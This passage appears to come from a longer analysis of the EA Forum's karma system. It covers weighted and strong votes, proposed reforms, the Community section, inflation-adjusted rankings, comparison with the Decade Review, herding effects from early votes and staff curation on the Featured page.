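Linch wanted somebody to rank the same posts by weighted and by unweighted karma, though he recognised it would be hard to say which ranking was correct. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, even though the Forum stores the votes and Charles He offered to share his data. A graph discussed in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* shows karma rising sharply around December 2018, which a commenter attributed to the switch to weighted votes that year, but higher totals don't show whether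 the order of posts changed. Recounting old votes would show that, though it couldn't recover the votes a hidden post would have received if more people had seen it.

### The proposed reforms

The proposals deal with different problems. The table shows the score each would give Jason's example, in which nine 2-point upvotes and strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 currently add up to −6. These calculated scores assume that nobody changes how they vote.

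| Reform | What changes | Score in Jason's example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on weight | Strong votes stop growing at 1,000 karma, so they are worth at most 6 | 0 |
| Rationed strong votes | Each user gets a limited number per week or month | −6, or +12 if the downvoters have none left |
| Jason's limit on strong votes | When the software decides whether to hide a comment, at most a third of the votes on each side count as strong | +5 |
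| Distinct upvoters | Vote weight depends on how many different people have upvoted a user, minus those who have downvoted them | Depends on the new weights |
| Optional equal-weight view | Readers can choose to see scores with every vote worth 1 | +6 for readers who choose it |

A cap would keep some protection against trolls and new accounts while reducing the power of the most established users. Michael Dickens said he would accept weighting more readily with a cap at around 1,000 karma. A cap would not address users below it who always cast strong votes, or Jason's 5–4 split.

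In 2022, Ian David Moss proposed rationing strong votes through a monthly allowance. He had pointed out that a user with a 7-point vote can move two comments 14 points apart by upvoting one and downvoting the other. CEA had mentioned a limit in 2018 as a simple remedy if people abused strong votes. Rationing might also encourage cautious users to cast more strong votes. Linch said he would be more inclined to use them if he had an allowance that expired.

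Jason's proposed rule for hiding comments resembles cloture, the parliamentary procedure for ending a debate, which usually needs more than a simple majority. Besides the limit on strong votes, he would require downvotes to exceed upvotes by a margin that depends on the number of votes. Four downvotes against three upvotes wouldn't be enough to hide a comment, but forty against thirty would. This is the most precise remedy for a minority hiding a comment, though it wouldn't stop the same minority from lowering the comment's position.

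Knight Lee suggested counting distinct upvoters, which would stop a small group of friends from building up one another's vote weight by upvoting everything they write. In 2022, Charles He similarly suggested making repeated upvotes from the same people count for less. St Jules worried that this could make minority interests less visible, since their few supporters would keep upvoting one another.

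Users voted on each suggestion in Young's list of possible reforms to effective altruism. Among the ideas for changing karma, Jason's proposal for an optional equal-weight view scored highest, with 51 points. A weekly cap on strong votes got 21 and equal votes for everyone got 12. Of these three, only Jason's proposal scored above Young's marker comment, which had 23 points and said that nothing below it should happen. As titotal pointed out, it is odd to use the existing voting system to decide whether that system is good. Letting readers choose would avoid having to settle the weights for everyone, and might show which ranking they prefer, but people who never open their settings would still see the current scores.

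CEA has adopted none of these five reforms. The EA Forum's table of vote weights still goes up to 16 points. When a user in Howard's thread suggested showing voting advice beside the buttons, Cheng added the idea to the backlog but doubted that it justified using the team's limited resources. The changes in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* affected the wording beside the karma buttons and the count of voters, not the weights. In 2026 Cheng estimated in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that the team's work on the site was equivalent to a little over one and a half full-time employees. Tremlett, who had defended the weights in Howard's thread, now runs the site. Etherington expects the new codebase to make features quicker to build and has invited users to argue for the ones they want.

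*How democratic is effective altruism really* introduced the Forum to an essay in which Jacobs took his criticism to a wider audience. Some readers complained that it repeated old arguments without answering the replies to them. Another reader called the earlier debates "inconclusive" and said the people able to act on the proposals either had not found them convincing or had more important things to do.

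## Judging whether karma finds the best posts

Karma could reward the wrong posts even if everyone's vote counted equally, a criticism that Lizka Vaintrob and a colleague on the Forum's team made early in 2023. Most people who vote on a post upvote it, so its karma depends heavily on how many readers feel able to vote. Far more readers have a view on the movement's culture or the Forum's font than on a technical flaw in randomised trials, so posts about culture or fonts can get more karma.

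The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all Community posts, which are about the EA movement itself, although Community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Newcomers who want to judge the Forum often start with its top posts, so they get a skewed picture of it. Authors may also learn to write about whatever gets votes. Posts with broad appeal stay on the Frontpage longer, where they collect more votes.

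A post can get more karma than another because more people read it, even if a smaller share of them upvote it. Suppose 40 people read a post on forecasting and all upvote it, while 600 read a post about the movement and a third upvote it. With 1-point votes and no downvotes, the first post gets 40 karma and the second gets 200. A commenter also pointed out that a divisive post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes ties with a niche post that has 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

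### Whether broad appeal is a fault

One commenter, Amber, thought this might be fine. She took high karma as a sign that a post was interesting and that she could follow it, which is what a general reader needs to know. She added that most readers will never be qualified to judge a specialist post. In her experience, high-karma posts were rarely bad, but plenty of good posts had low karma.

Lizka replied that karma didn't need to be proportional to a post's value, and that its main purpose was to help people find what was most useful to read. That leaves less to disagree about. If Amber is right, the posts at the top of the list are worth reading, and the main loss is posts that drop down the list before the people who could use them see them.

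Another commenter wanted to see specific posts that karma had overrated or underrated. They feared that calling popular topics trivial could become a way to shut down debates, especially ones started by newer users. The top comment on a post about Wytham Abbey had dismissed the whole reaction as bikeshedding, or arguing about trivial things because they are easy to discuss. Lizka answered that bikeshedding would arise whatever people cared about. Even among threads about the Forum itself, she said, one about fonts will attract more people than one about fact-checking.

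Her answer explains the mechanism well but doesn't give the missing examples. The top ten posts of 2022 were all Community posts, but that doesn't show they deserved less attention. FTX collapsed that November, and people needed to discuss it. But Lizka (2023), in *AMA*, found on a quick look that Community posts also led in 2019 and 2023, and to some extent in 2021, though less so in 2020.

Lizka also compared the karma of posts she had picked for the Forum's email digest, leaving out roughly the top three in each edition. The Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. She called this a bad check because it relied on her own judgement of quality. If it is roughly right, an ordinary Community post has a modest advantage, and the extreme imbalance exists only among the very top posts.

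### Moving Community posts off the main list

In 2019, Community posts had their own page. The team later put them back among the other posts but deducted 25 points from each when ordering the Frontpage. This removed a quarter of the score of a post with 100 karma but only a twelfth for a post with 300, so it had the smallest effect on the posts that dominated the Frontpage.

In a May 2022 comment on *Revisiting the karma system*, Holly Morgan went through the 13 posts then on the Frontpage. Three were there despite the deduction for posts with the Community label. Two more were about the movement but lacked the label. Linch suggested deducting 75 or 100 points instead.

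CEA went further by moving Community posts to a section lower down the page for a month's trial, as Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023) announced in *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*. Comments on those posts no longer appeared in the home page's list of recent discussion, and only moderators and their helpers could apply the Community label. Readers could undo most of this in their settings.

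Of 45 people who answered a survey about the trial, 73% rated the change above the midpoint of a seven-point scale and 16% rated it below. In March, *Design changes and the community section* (Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023) announced that the Community section would stay, collapsed by default. Readers had complained of getting sucked into Community discussions they didn't think were worth their time, and *Forum update* (2023) repeated this complaint in May.

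The effect on reading is harder to establish. In March the team saw no significant fall in engagement with Community posts relative to others, and a thread about an article in *TIME* had 159 comments. One reader wondered how the change could have improved things so much if people were reading Community posts as much as before. By July, Lizka thought engagement with Community posts had almost certainly fallen, but there was also less big news to discuss. Growth in the total time people spent on the Forum had also stalled, and she didn't know why. CEA had moved the posts for everybody at once, a few months after the FTX collapse, so comparing figures from before and after can't separate the effect of the new section from that of calmer news.

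Deciding what counts as a Community post is still awkward. The team considered exempting organisations' updates but worried that an organisation's own posts would then appear on the main list while criticism of it went into the section below. Lizka, who has since left the team, has written that she still fairly often sees posts in the wrong category.

The Community section also leaves authors' incentives largely unchanged, because CEA changed where Community posts appear but still gives them as much karma per vote as any other post. One commenter proposed reducing the weight of votes on Community posts, so that a 2-point vote would count as 1.33 points and a 6-point vote as 4.

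### Comparing posts from different years

Karma totals have also grown over time, because the Forum has gained readers and the average vote counts for more. One post from 2014 had 70 karma from 69 votes in 2019. By June 2022 it had 179 karma from 125 votes, so the 56 later votes had added an average of almost 2 points each. Sorting posts by raw karma therefore tends to put recent ones first.

CEA's correction, which JP Addison explained under *Revisiting the karma system*, divides a post's karma by the average for roughly the month in which it appeared:

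adjusted karma = post's karma ÷ average karma of posts from about the same month

In a made-up example, a 2015 post has 30 karma and the average for its month is 10, while a 2022 post has 120 karma and the average for its month is 48. The older post scores 3 and the newer one 2.5, so the older post ranks higher despite having a quarter of the karma.

The formula doesn't account for when people voted. An old post that people still read collects today's heavier votes, but the software divides its total by the low average for the month it was published. This favours old classics, as Addison acknowledged.

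Even so, Michael St Jules complained in June 2022 that recent posts dominated the adjusted list. Most of the top posts were about a year old or less, and four of the first nine to eleven were about three months old or less. One likely reason is that the formula corrects for average karma but not for how widely karma varies between posts. If a month in 2022 averages 48 karma because many posts get very little and a few get hundreds, its best post might have 480 and score 10. A post from the 2015 month would have needed 100 karma to match it, when far fewer people were voting.

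St Jules suggested dividing by the average of each month's best posts instead. That would give the top posts of every period similar scores, which may overrate those from the early years. The Forum published more than three times as many posts in 2020 as in 2018, and the best of 300 posts is probably better than the best of 100. Recent posts may therefore deserve some of their dominance, but no formula based on karma alone can determine how much.

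### Karma and the Decade Review

Testing whether karma finds the best posts requires a separate measure of quality. Nathan Young's *Improving Karma* (2022) uses the Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored old posts from −9 to +9 according to how valuable they had been. Young checked where the Review's top 150 posts ranked among the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, and more than half of those 150 posts weren't among the 371. Young gave karma "a passing grade".

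The 0.47 correlation is less informative than it looks, because Young assigned every missing post a karma rank of 1,000, whether its real rank was 372 or 3,000. If exactly half the posts were missing and the rest were spread evenly between ranks 1 and 371, about 97% of the variation in the karma ranks would come from the gap between listed and missing posts, and only 3% from the order of the listed ones. If missing posts were assigned a rank of 400 instead, the gap would account for about two thirds. So the correlation mostly shows that posts near the top of the Review were more likely than those further down to make the karma list. It is only weak evidence about whether karma put the listed posts in the right order.

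The missing half is also a little less damning than it sounds. Young made the comparison about six months after the Review, so his karma list could include newer posts that nobody could have scored in the Review. St Jules found many recent posts near the top of that list, and these may have pushed a good number of older ones below 371.

Other features of the test also make karma look more accurate than it is. People can only score posts they remember, and karma helped determine which posts they read. A good post that dropped out of view within a day in 2016 would probably do badly on both measures, which would count as agreement. Young thought the Review undervalued posts that had helped a small group a great deal, and those are the posts karma is thought to miss.

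A commenter compared karma with researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of posts' impact and found correlations close to Young's. Together, the two results suggest that karma reflects some of a post's value but misses much of it.

Young also estimated the dollar value of better ranking. His model gave a median of around $9 million, with a 90% range from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million. Nearly all the inputs were guesses, including how much karma influences what people write. A commenter pointed out that the software had misread one of these inputs, and that after a correction there was about a 50% chance of roughly no benefit. Young agreed to make the change. The model is a reason to look into ranking, but its dollar figure is not reliable.

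One of his remedies was a ranking based on the votes of about 50 people chosen by CEA. It would be easy to build, but anyone who thinks karma favours insiders would like it even less than the current system.

### How much the first votes matter

Chance may also affect which posts rise. In 2018 a commenter brought up a randomised experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor had published in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, the researchers gave some new comments on a social news site an artificial first vote. Of 101,281 comments, 4,049 got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and the rest got neither.

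Comments given an artificial upvote were 32% more likely to be upvoted by their first viewer than untouched comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, which cancelled the effect on the score. Artificial upvotes raised scores in threads on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics or information technology.

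On the EA Forum, the author's automatic strong upvote gives every new post a similar head start. If Forum readers follow early votes as readers did on the news site, a head start of 9 points would add more than 9 points to the final score. The percentages don't apply here, because they come from comments on another site that each got one extra vote, and because regular Forum users may know that most of a new post's score comes from its author's vote.

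The reassuring result about downvotes is harder to apply to the Forum. Readers can upvote a post only if they see it, so an early downvote that moves a post off the Frontpage could do lasting harm even if Forum readers are just as willing to correct unfair scores.

### Curation by staff

Ian David Moss said that a post that had taken five months and hundreds of hours spent less than a day on the Frontpage, while a link he could put up in five minutes got more engagement. In September 2022, CEA began curating posts, returning them to the top of the Frontpage with a star beside them. Lizka made the final choice, and one of her stated reasons for curating a post was that readers had overlooked it because it had a dull title or was posted at an unlucky time.

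Staff selection now has a much larger role. In July, *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a new homepage for posts that could change how people use their money or careers to do good. The old Frontpage remains as "New & Upvoted", and logged-in users can make it their default. Tremlett expected to pick about six posts a week. He also features nearly every post that passes 100 karma, to guard against his own blind spots, and expected this to add about two more a week.

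Community posts don't qualify by karma, though moderators can still add them by hand. Tremlett thinks they already get enough reward from votes and comments. He guessed that many critiques of CEA would be left out for the same reason, unless they might change where resources go, such as by persuading someone to fund a rival platform.

Nick Laing tested the criteria with five posts he admired. Tremlett would have featured three of them, but not a motivational post or one arguing that effective altruism is a question and not an ideology, though the latter would have qualified through its karma. Laing noted that 100 karma might become harder to reach once new posts no longer appear on the default page, which would weaken this safeguard. Another user, jackchang110, objected that the page would give popular posts even more readers and unpopular ones fewer.

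That is a fair description of the karma route, but hand-picking can bring attention to niche posts. When the user Abraham raised one such post, Tremlett replied that he had featured it, and that previously it would probably have got little karma and disappeared from view quickly. After the trial he decided to keep the page, citing a graph as one of the main reasons. In November 2026 Tremlett was still curating posts, on a team that had shrunk to himself and one developer, so what the page features depends heavily on what one person has time to read.
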